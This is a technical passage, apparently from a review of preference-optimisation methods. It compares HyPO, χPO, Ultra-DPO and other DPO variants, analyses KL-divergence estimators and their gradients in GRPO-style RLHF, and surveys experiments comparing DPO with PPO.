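Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models on the Reddit summaries for one pass, with λ = 0.0001. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries from each model. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reward-model score | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
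| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 2.43 ± 0.10 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

At a KL of 49 nats, the penalty adds only 0.005 to a loss that starts at 0.69, yet the larger model's KL was 20 nats lower than with DPO. This is probably because DPO's gradient shrinks once a pair has a wide margin, while the KL penalty's gradient does not. When Song and colleagues extended training to five passes, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO did.

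A KL of 49 nats is still nearly 1 nat per token for summaries of at most 53 tokens, so HyPO did not keep the policy very close to the reference. Song and colleagues report only one setting for each method, so it is unclear whether DPO with a larger β would have done as well at the same KL.

They then trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0 per cent before training to 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These runs test the KL penalty less directly, because HyPO also penalised every token in a fresh response by 0.02. For a 305-token response, this is equivalent to 6.1 nats of log-ratio. HyPO made little difference in maths, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.9 per cent to 73.6 with DPO and 73.8 with HyPO.

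Generating responses made training several times slower. On the summaries, DPO took one to two hours and HyPO took four to five. On UltraFeedback, DPO took three hours and HyPO took 18. HyPO still needs neither a reward model nor the network that PPO uses to predict future rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate on the summaries remains below PPO's, and suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

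### Later uses of fresh samples

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* follows HyPO in using stored pairs to learn preferences and unlabelled responses to control the KL. Its method, ComPO, tries random changes to the model's output layer and moves in the direction of those that make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The version with a theoretical guarantee rejects any step that would take the exact reverse KL above a limit. The practical version, which has no guarantee, shortens the step when the average log-ratio per token of fresh responses exceeds a threshold. The fresh responses change only the size of the step, so they slow a policy that has already drifted but don't push it back towards the reference.

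*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh responses for almost the opposite purpose. It rewards each response with the policy's own implicit reward, β₁ℓ, and subtracts a KL penalty of β₂ℓ. Both terms are multiples of the same log-ratio, so their combined gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL multiplied by (β₁ − β₂) and a weight. If β₂ is larger, the method is equivalent to HyPO. If β₁ is larger, it rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

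In experiments by He and colleagues, the best results came with β₁ larger than β₂. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way on Anthropic-HH beat its starting model in 87.8 per cent of comparisons, against 84.3 per cent for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate over the starting model was 77.9 per cent, against 68.7 per cent for DPO. When β₂ was at or above β₁, both the KL and the win rate were low. As β₂ approached zero, the KL rose sharply and the win rate fell.

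This seems to contradict HyPO, in which a net penalty raised the win rate. The runs may have been on different sides of the over-optimisation peak. The DPO policy that HyPO improved on had moved 69 nats from its reference, whereas He and colleagues searched for a good regularisation strength for each method. A well-tuned DPO policy has less to gain from another penalty. Rewarding distance from the reference is risky if the policy has already drifted. In the four-response example, D has the highest log-ratio, so Ultra-DPO with β₁ larger would make D even more likely. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the coverage of the preference data and can lead to reward hacking.

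### When an exact KL penalty is too weak

Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of e^−30, about one in ten trillion, and training raises it to 0.1 while shrinking every other response by a tenth. The response is now 10¹² times as likely as before. The reverse KL is

0.1·ln(10¹²) + 0.9·ln 0.9 ≈ 2.7 nats,

which is small by the standards of the experiments above. The logarithm turns a factor of a trillion into 28. Song and colleagues note that at a KL of κ the ratio for a response y can be as large as about exp(κ/π(y)). HyPO therefore cannot rule out such a move, however accurately it estimates the KL.

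A modest reward error is enough to cause it. With β = 0.05, the exact KL-regularised optimum gives this response a probability of 0.1 if the reward model overrates it by 1.4. Preference pairs sampled from the reference would almost never contain the response, so the data would not correct the error.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence charges far more. Writing z for the ratio π/π_ref, it is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(z − 1)²] = ½·(E_π[z] − 1).

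It averages the ratio itself, without the logarithm. For the same move it comes to about 50 billion.

### How χPO changes the DPO loss

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used this divergence to build χ²-preference optimisation (χPO). They start from a general rule. If the penalty is E_ref[f(z)] for a suitable convex function f, the reward at the optimum equals β·f′(z) plus a constant for the prompt. The KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = z·log z, and the rule then gives DPO's implicit reward, β·log z. χPO adds the χ² and KL penalties together, so that

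f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z·log z, and f′(z) = z + log z.

The χPO loss is the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z. The algorithm also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair, so the pair contributes no gradient once its margin passes a limit. The logarithm is needed because a pure χ² penalty can make the optimal policy give a response zero probability, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy. The theory holds for any positive weight on the KL term.

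If rewards differ by at most R, the optimal χPO policy makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does. Under a KL penalty, the limit is e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21 for χPO and 485 million for KL. In the example above, the reward error of 1.4 would raise the response's probability under χPO by a factor of 26, to about two in a trillion.

This strictness also holds back good responses that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose a response has a true reward 1.4 higher than the rest and a reference probability of 0.001. With β = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy produces it almost every time, while the χPO optimum produces it 2.6 per cent of the time. The limit applies to the whole response, so for one of 305 tokens, a ratio of 21 allows each token's probability to rise by only 1 per cent on average.

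### Why the penalty amounts to caution

Huang and colleagues describe χPO as pessimistic about rewards that the data leave uncertain, and the χ² divergence has the right form for this. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on a response and ε² the average squared error on the reference's responses. The average error on the responses of another policy π satisfies

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[z·|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[z²]·E_ref[e²]) = ε·√C_π,

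where C_π = E_π[z] = 1 + 2χ²(π‖π_ref). The proof in the paper applies the same steps to errors in reward differences, since a constant shift has no effect on the policy.

C_π therefore measures how well accuracy on the reference's responses carries over to π. Because ε·√C_π is at most ½(β·C_π + ε²/β), subtracting β·χ² from the estimated reward removes the part that grows with distance from the reference. The remainder is at most ½(β + ε²/β) for every policy. A KL penalty with a similar β cannot do this, since C_π was about 10¹¹ in the example where the KL was 2.7.

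A small example with 100 preference pairs, adapted from a construction by Huang and colleagues, shows the difference when both penalties are exact. The reference writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5 per cent of the time, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. By chance, neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model gets them the wrong way round.

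With β = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy produces the bad rare response 60 per cent of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, compared with 0.255 for the reference. The χPO policy, fitted to the same mistaken rewards, produces the bad response 3 per cent of the time and averages 0.47. Raising β to 0.2 increases the KL-regularised policy's average to 0.42. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best β, this policy's shortfall against the safe response shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n as the number of pairs n grows, compared with 1/√n for χPO.

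### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

Theorists express the benefit as a coverage requirement. For any comparison policy π*, if β is chosen to suit it, χPO's true average reward is at most a constant times √(C_π*/n) below that of π*. This is a single-policy guarantee because only π* has to be well covered. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the largest C_π of any policy the model could represent. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends χPO to private and corrupted preference data, likewise attributes DPO's dependence on all policies to its lack of pessimism.

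The difference is large for language models. A policy that samples four responses from the reference and keeps the best one makes no response more than four times as likely as it is under the reference, so its C is at most 4, however long the responses are. The reference itself has a C of 1, so χPO with enough data cannot end up much worse than its starting point. A policy that always writes one particular 305-token text can have a C of 10^92.

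The theorem has several practical limits. Its constant includes e^(2R), which is about 7 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. The best β depends on the coverage of π*, which nobody knows beforehand, and a β chosen without knowing it gives a bound proportional to C_π* instead of its square root. Preferences must also follow the Bradley–Terry model. For preferences that can be cyclic, Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee, and they offer an iterative version of χPO that needs broader coverage.

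The theorem also assumes that the implicit reward β(z + log z) varies only within a fixed range over all responses, including those absent from the data. Much of the protection against unseen responses comes from this assumption. In the four-response example with β = 1, the χPO loss is 0.07 for the harmless policy (0.64, 0.16, 0.15, 0.05) and 0.19 for the drifted policy (0.08, 0.02, 0.05, 0.85), so χPO distinguishes between the two policies, unlike DPO. But its loss contains no term for D. Under the drifted policy, D's implicit reward is 22.8 higher than B's. A tighter bound would exclude that policy, but training on A and B does not enforce the bound for D. Clipping does not help because it applies only to stored pairs.

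Finally, the guarantee assumes that the response pairs came from π_ref. If they came from another model, a small ratio π/π_ref no longer means that the data cover the response, and χPO may penalise the wrong responses, as PEPO's simulation showed.

### The limit of DPO with a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues derived RPO's simple loss from their pessimistic objective by swapping the order of its two optimisations, so that the least favourable reward function is chosen first and the policy is then optimised for it. The swap is valid if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex set.

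Huang and colleagues use their example of rare responses to show that DPO with a supervised loss can return the wrong policy, whatever the weight on the supervised term. Suppose the model can represent only the correct reward function and the one that confuses the two rare responses. Both fit the data equally well, and the policies they produce give the stored responses the same probabilities, so the DPO loss and the supervised loss are each the same for both policies.

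If the model could also represent the average of the two functions, the method would select that average, which gives both rare responses a value of 0.5. With 100 pairs and β = 0.1, the resulting policy would produce the bad response only 1 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that using a supervised loss does not give a single-policy guarantee for every class of models. The proof relies on a model with just two options and on a tie being broken the wrong way. This result is narrower than their conclusion that a supervised loss is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization", and the loss can still be useful in practice. In a comparison in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), both DPO and RPO outperformed PPO, which had severely over-optimised its reward model.

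### χPO in experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
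| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform equally well. A small β or a second pass harms χPO much less, which matters to a developer who cannot tune carefully, though four passes at β = 0.05 still lowered its performance by 8 points. χPO also had a much lower KL than DPO at the same β, partly because its penalty adds a χ² term to DPO's full KL term. Comparing the two at equal KL would be a better test of the choice of divergence.

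The later comparisons with IS-DPO and PEPO support the claim that χPO resists over-optimisation, but they do not show that it consistently leads in quality. χPO's guarantee did not apply to the UltraFeedback runs in either comparison, because π_ref did not generate the responses.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, object to both KL and χ² because they compare token probabilities rather than meanings. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean much the same, whereas "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter but means something else. Their method, GANPO, trains two small networks to distinguish the policy's internal representations from the reference's, and penalises the policy when they succeed. But it computes these representations on the stored responses, so like DPO it doesn't directly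 measure what the policy now writes.

### Matching the repair to the fault

Fresh responses from the trained policy help identify the fault. If their average log-ratio is far higher than the estimate from the stored pairs, the penalty is not capturing the drift, and HyPO is the more direct remedy. Song and colleagues' λ of 0.0001 is a reasonable first value if the developer sums log-ratios over whole responses, as they did. If the average is modest but quality has fallen and a few responses have extreme log-ratios, a stronger divergence is worth trying.

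The χ² divergence is a poor metric to monitor. A response that the policy generates once in 10,000 times, with a ratio of 10¹², adds 50 million to the χ² divergence but only 0.003 nats to the KL. A sample of 400 responses would probably not include it. The largest log-ratio in the sample is easier to interpret.

A developer who faces both faults can apply the χ² penalty to fresh responses. Huang and colleagues analysed a form of RLHF that subtracts β·z from the reward of each response the policy writes, and its guarantee does not need the bound on implicit rewards. However, the ratio z can be very large for long responses. At a KL of 69 nats, as in the larger DPO model above, a typical ratio is about 10³⁰, so a single response could dominate an update unless the developer caps the penalty. A cap weakens the penalty where the policy has moved furthest, so it is better to add the penalty at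 the start of training than after the policy has drifted.

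## Correcting the KL term when online training reuses samples

HyPO estimates its penalty from responses freshly sampled from the current policy. But generating text is slow, so in large reinforcement-learning runs, developers usually generate a big batch of responses and make several updates with it. After the first update, the responses come from an older copy of the policy, π_old. Some systems generate text on separate machines while training continues, so their responses may be ten or twenty updates out of date.

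Responses can be off-policy even when the weights are current, because developers generate them with fast inference programs such as vLLM, which differ from the training software in numerical precision and other details. *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a tool in Hugging Face's open-source TRL library, warns that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities. A KL penalty averaged over these responses has the same fault as the penalty in DPO, usually on a smaller scale. Many implementations also make a second mistake, even with fresh samples, by differentiating an estimate of the KL in a way that doesn't give the gradient of the KL itself.

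### K1, K2 and K3

Let ℓ now be the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) of a single token, given the text before it. Three estimators of the reverse KL, which the researcher John Schulman described in a blog post, are in common use:

- K1 = ℓ
- K2 = ½ℓ²
- K3 = π_ref/π_θ − 1 + ℓ

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that K1 and K3 are both unbiased, so each averages to exactly the KL over tokens sampled from the policy. K3 adds π_ref/π_θ − 1 to K1, a term that averages zero under the policy. The added term makes every value non-negative and cancels most of the noise when the two policies are close. For example, if the reference gives tokens A and B probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 for K1 to 0.0007 for K3. K2 is biased, but only slightly when the policies are similar.

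An unbiased value does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. The policy's weights affect both the estimate k for each token and how often the policy produces that token, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E_θ[k] = E_θ[∇k] + E_θ[k·s],

where s is the gradient of the token's log-probability. Code that adds k to the loss and differentiates it computes only the first part. Code that subtracts k from the reward treats it as a constant and computes only the second.

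The table applies this to the example from the first section, where the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The last two columns show the average gradient with respect to A's score. The correct value is 0.20. A positive gradient means that training lowers A's score, which moves the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator | Value on A | Value on B | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
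|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

K1 works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss, where it only adds noise. K2 gives the right gradient in the loss, although its value is biased. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL. K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. It penalises B, which is already too rare, more than A because B's probability has changed by a larger factor.

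Using K3 in the loss also changes the optimal policy. Tang and Munos show that the optimum becomes β·π_ref/(λ − r), where r is the reward and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier prompt, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, setting β = 0.05 gives the worse response an optimal probability of about two in a hundred million under the intended objective, but 4.5 per cent under K3.

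### The KL term in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the best-known algorithm that puts K3 in the loss. For each prompt, π_old generates a group of responses. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, which the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. For each token, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio w = π_θ/π_old, with clipping, and subtracts β·K3. The ratio corrects only the reward term for stale samples, leaving the KL term uncorrected.

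The gradient of K3 for one token is

∇K3 = (1 − π_ref/π_θ)·s.

If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy has reduced it to 0.001, the factor is 1 − 100 = −99, and training pushes the token's probability up strongly. The current policy would sample this token about once in a thousand draws. If the samples come from π_old, which still gave it a probability of 0.1, the token appears about once in ten draws, so the average push is a hundred times too strong.

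K3 is weak in the opposite case, when the policy favours a token far more than the reference does, and this case matters more for drift. The K3 factor, 1 − π_ref/π_θ, approaches 1, while the factor in the KL gradient, ℓ, keeps growing. For response D in the drifted policy (0.08, 0.02, 0.05, 0.85), the factor is 0.94 with K3 and 2.83 with the true KL.

Multiplying K3 by w, and differentiating the product, fixes both problems. Since ∇w = w·s,

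∇(w·K3) = w·s·(π_ref/π_θ − 1 + ℓ) + w·(1 − π_ref/π_θ)·s = w·ℓ·s.

The terms in π_ref/π_θ cancel, which leaves the KL gradient reweighted from π_old to π_θ. In the example, the factor changes from −99 to 0.01·log 0.01 = −0.046. On fresh samples, w equals 1, but the correction still changes the factor from −99 to −4.6 because differentiating w adds the missing second part of the gradient.

The whole product w·K3 should be differentiated, including the weight, because its average over tokens from π_old equals the KL for all values of the policy's parameters. In IS-DPO, the weight should instead be held constant, because the weighted penalty averages to the variance of the log-ratio rather than the KL, and differentiating the weight would give the wrong gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) recommends a constant weight for losses based on sampled KL estimates. This works for K2, whose gradient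 is then w·ℓ·s, the same as that of the fully differentiated w·K3, but K3 with a constant weight still follows the gradient of the forward KL.

### DeepSeek's correction

In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used the differentiated product w·K3 to train a large open model over thousands of reinforcement-learning steps. The company explains that plain K3 gives "disproportionately large, unbounded weights" to tokens that have become much rarer than under the reference, and that the resulting noise builds up over successive updates, lowers the quality of later samples and makes training unstable. DeepSeek-AI reports that the correction helps training converge stably, but does not isolate its effect in an experiment.

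The same run used other measures against stale or mismatched samples. One drops the reward term but keeps the KL term for a response that scored below its group's average, if the policy has since moved too far from the probabilities recorded at generation. Another corrects a mismatch caused by top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. A discarded token has zero probability under the sampling distribution but not under π_θ, which breaks the support condition for importance sampling. DeepSeek-AI therefore stores the list of permitted tokens and restricts π_θ to the same list during training.

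The reward term needs a correction too. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, combined the KL gradient with a reward gradient estimated from the reference's responses without weights. In a small simulation, training this way did not reach the optimal policy. They propose an alternative that needs no weights. At the optimum, r − βℓ for a whole response is the same for every response to a prompt, so they minimise its variance over the available samples. With two responses, this resembles IPO with the difference in reward in place of the preference. It also shares IPO's limitation that the proof of a unique optimum requires samples covering every response the reference can generate.

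### Token-level and sequence-level KL

Even a correct gradient for each token's KL is only part of the gradient for the whole response. The sequence-level gradient is

E_θ[Σ_t s_t·(ℓ_t + ℓ_(t+1) + … + ℓ_T)],

where T is the length of the response. Each token is charged for its own log-ratio and for those of all later tokens, because it influences what the policy writes next. K2 or w·K3 in the loss charges it only for ℓ_t.

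Suppose the policy and the reference both start a response with a or b, each with probability 0.5. After a, the two continue identically, but after b their continuations differ by a KL of 3 nats. The first token's log-ratio is zero, so a token-level loss makes the continuation after b more like the reference's but does not make b less likely. A sequence-level loss also lowers b's logit, with a gradient of 0.5·0.5·3 = 0.75.

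Tang and Munos measured the difference by training a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion, using only the KL between them. With plain K3 in the loss, the KL hardly fell. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, and it stayed close to its reference. In that experiment, K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient achieved about the same reward at a given KL. The two directions of the KL are nearly equal when the policy is close to its reference, so the choice of gradient matters mainly once the policy has moved far away.

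For stale samples, an exact sequence-level correction must reweight the preceding text as well as the current token. The weight for a term that involves ℓ_j is the product of the ratios for all tokens up to j. Like IS-DPO's weights, these products have very high variance for long responses.

Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids this variance, but the preceding text still follows the distribution of π_old, not that of the current policy. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of another training library, bounds the resulting bias by a quantity that grows with the square of the response's length and in proportion to the largest difference between the two policies at any token. DeepSeek's correction has this bias, so its gradient is unbiased only for the token-level KL on prefixes sampled from π_old. The compromise is reasonable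 when the samples are a few updates old, but much less so for long responses from a policy that differs greatly from the current one.

### Putting the KL in the reward

Putting K1 in the reward gives the full sequence-level gradient on fresh samples, because each token's update then takes into account the penalties on later tokens. To test whether this helps in practice, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with fresh samples, using K1 or K3 in the reward or the loss and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

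The results largely match the gradients in the table above. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss made training unstable in several runs, probably because it adds noise without regularisation. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6 per cent on maths tests and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's was 16 per cent on maths and 4 per cent on the sciences.

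Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on stale samples, using responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. The task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Training was unstable with no KL penalty, with K1 in the loss and with K3 in the reward. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it. With Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems at a delay of 10 updates, K1 in the reward again produced the better model. No version has an unbiased sequence-level gradient in these runs, so a penalty with a biased gradient can still be useful.

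The experiments did not include K2 or DeepSeek's w·K3, so they do not show whether w·K3 would match K1 in the reward. The tasks also have answers that a program can check, so there was no learned reward model to over-optimise. On these tasks, a larger β generally lowered performance, and on a code-reasoning task with fresh samples the model did best with no penalty.

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which creates another problem when the KL penalty is part of the reward. Suppose four responses are all correct, with rewards of 1 and KL estimates of 5, 6, 7 and 8 nats. With β = 0.01, the adjusted rewards run from 0.95 down to 0.92. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These would be identical with β = 0.0001, so β no longer controls the strength of the penalty for this prompt.

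Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this distortion in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* and report that putting the KL in the reward made GRPO collapse. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that subtract an average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which probably explains much of the apparent disagreement. Yao and colleagues' method computes GRPO's advantage from the original rewards and then, for each token, subtracts β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios. This keeps the sequence-level gradient and lets β set the strength of the penalty. The method raised the share of maths problems that their main large model solved at least once in 16 attempts, with less drift than the usual penalty in the loss. Their derivation assumes fresh samples, so stale samples still need importance weights.

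### What training libraries do by default

TRL sets β = 0 by default, which turns off the KL term and saves the memory that the reference model would occupy. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published methods, lists β = 0 for several popular successors to GRPO and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. Raising β alone adds the uncorrected K3 estimator to the loss. Applying DeepSeek's correction also requires enabling `use_bias_correction_kl`, which is off by default.

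By default, TRL corrects for the difference between vLLM and the training software. It divides the training software's probability for the whole response by vLLM's, and discards the response if the ratio exceeds 3. Long responses are more likely to be discarded because small differences compound over tokens. If the training software gives every token 1.01 times the probability that vLLM did, the ratio is 2.7 after 100 tokens and 21 after 305, so only the shorter response is kept. The documented formulas apply this ratio to the reward term and contain no KL term, so the correction may not cover the KL penalty.

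Other libraries let users use K1 in the reward by changing configuration settings. Shah and colleagues list the settings for three of these libraries. In verl, they are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`.

### A checklist for the KL term

1. Find out whose samples the average uses. Save each token's log-probability from the inference program when it generates the response, and record how many updates old the response is. A ratio that compares only two sets of weights in the training software misses the difference between programs.
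2. Choose the estimator for its purpose. K3 on fresh responses is a good way to monitor the KL when the policies are close. For training, use K1 in the reward, or K2 or w·K3 in the loss.
3. Decide between reward and loss according to the algorithm. K1 in the reward suits methods that do not divide by the group's standard deviation. With standard GRPO, add the penalty after computing the advantage, or keep it in the loss and accept that it covers only the token-level KL.
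4. Match the weight to the estimator. Differentiate through w with K3, but hold it constant with K2. Correct the reward term for the same mismatch. Token-level weights are adequate while the ratios stay near 1, and fresher samples are safer than a product of hundreds of ratios once they do not.

The two-response example can also serve as a quick test of the code. With fresh samples, the average gradient of the penalty with respect to A's score should be 0.20. If A and B are sampled equally often, the weighted gradient should still be 0.20, whereas plain K3 in the loss gives 1.82.

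## Choosing between direct preference training and RLHF

Stale samples and mismatched inference programs are problems only when developers generate text during training. Direct preference training avoids both problems and does not need a separate reward model. However, it cannot score responses that are missing from the dataset, and its penalty does not account for most of what the current policy would write.

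### What each pipeline costs

| Pipeline | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | policy | reference | none |
| Online DPO | policy | reference, reward model | at least two per prompt |
| GRPO or RLOO | policy | reference, reward model | a group per prompt |
| PPO | policy, critic | reference, reward model | at least one per prompt |

PPO's critic predicts future rewards at each token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLOO avoids the memory needed for a critic by comparing each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. It says DPO keeps only the policy in memory. This is possible because stored responses never change, so a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and then unload that model. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*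 (2026) estimates that PPO training takes four to eight times the usual resources.

RLHF can also be harder to tune. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs. Before PPO, the model solved 38.6 per cent of introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered this to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised the solve rate to 44.4 per cent. The moving reference helps partly by loosening the KL penalty. A smaller project, *StatLLaMA* (2026), switched from GRPO to DPO because GRPO was unstable and complex.

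RLHF's bounded reward gives less protection in practice than in theory. Xu and colleagues clipped reward scores at 20 and set β to 0.1, so the bound from the coverage section, 2R′/β, allows a KL of 400 nats. With a bound this loose, most of the protection has to come from the penalty on fresh responses and from the reward model's accuracy.

### The online–offline gap in 2024

An online method learns from the policy's own new responses, but its reward model usually comes from the same stored pairs that an offline method uses, so it is not obvious that online training should do better. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four public datasets of summaries and chatbot responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters, labelling the stored pairs and judging the results. Both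 methods used the IPO loss. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the stored pairs. For the online runs, a preference model the same size as the policy learned from those pairs and then labelled fresh responses.

Both kinds of training over-optimised, but at the same reverse KL the online policies generally had higher win rates, and they peaked higher on all four datasets. The researchers searched over several settings for the offline runs and used only one online, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

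They tested five explanations. The first was that online training covers more responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. This barely helped, except on the dataset of chatbot comparisons. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, and light shuffling did little harm. The timing of the data therefore matters, because a pair is most useful while the policy still resembles the one that generated it.

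Poor response quality did not explain the gap either. Training on pairs generated by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, improved the offline policy only slightly. A likely reason is that the loss compares two good responses and never rewards the policy for producing either.

The third explanation was a difference in accuracy at telling good responses from bad. The separate preference models were more accurate than the policies used as classifiers. But an offline policy's accuracy on the stored pairs hardly correlated with its win rate, and the online policies won more often even though they ranked fewer than half of those pairs correctly.

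When the loss trained only on the winner of each pair, online data still gave better results than offline data on most datasets. With this loss, though, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap here than it does for IPO. Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

The most useful change to the offline data was to have the supervised fine-tuned model write at least one response in each pair, so that training starts close to on-policy. The new pairs did not clearly outperform the original ones, but the fine-tuned model had been trained on the original responses, so those were already close to what it would write.

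The experiments also showed that the reward model labelled the policy's responses less accurately as the policy moved away from the stored pairs, although it remained more accurate than the policies. Direct preference training leaves the policy unconstrained on unseen responses, whereas RLHF scores those responses, but the scores can be wrong. Off-policy corrected reward modelling retrains the reward model to try to correct these scores.

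### DPO against PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on chat, safety and programming. In their iterated DPO, the model writes new responses between rounds, and a reward model or a set of program tests labels them. The chat and safety results below are for Llama-2-7B, and the programming results for CodeLlama-34B.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
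| Chat, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming (%) | 38.6 | not tested | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| Competition programming (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

The chat result favours PPO over DPO, but not decisively. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45 to 29.

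DPO's safety depended heavily on how well the reference model matched the data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, DPO gave safe answers 55.4 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the preference data before running DPO raised the figure to 71.8 per cent. PPO scored above 99 per cent from either starting point. DPO's 95.8 per cent in the table also required removing pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe.

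On competition programming, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. After one pass through the data, the model produced many meaningless fragments and solved no problems. This is the most severe failure in the comparison, but the programming tasks do not test a learned reward model, because PPO's reward came from the programs' test results. PPO was not always better, however. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored slightly below the fine-tuned model at all three difficulty levels of the non-competition dataset.

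### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

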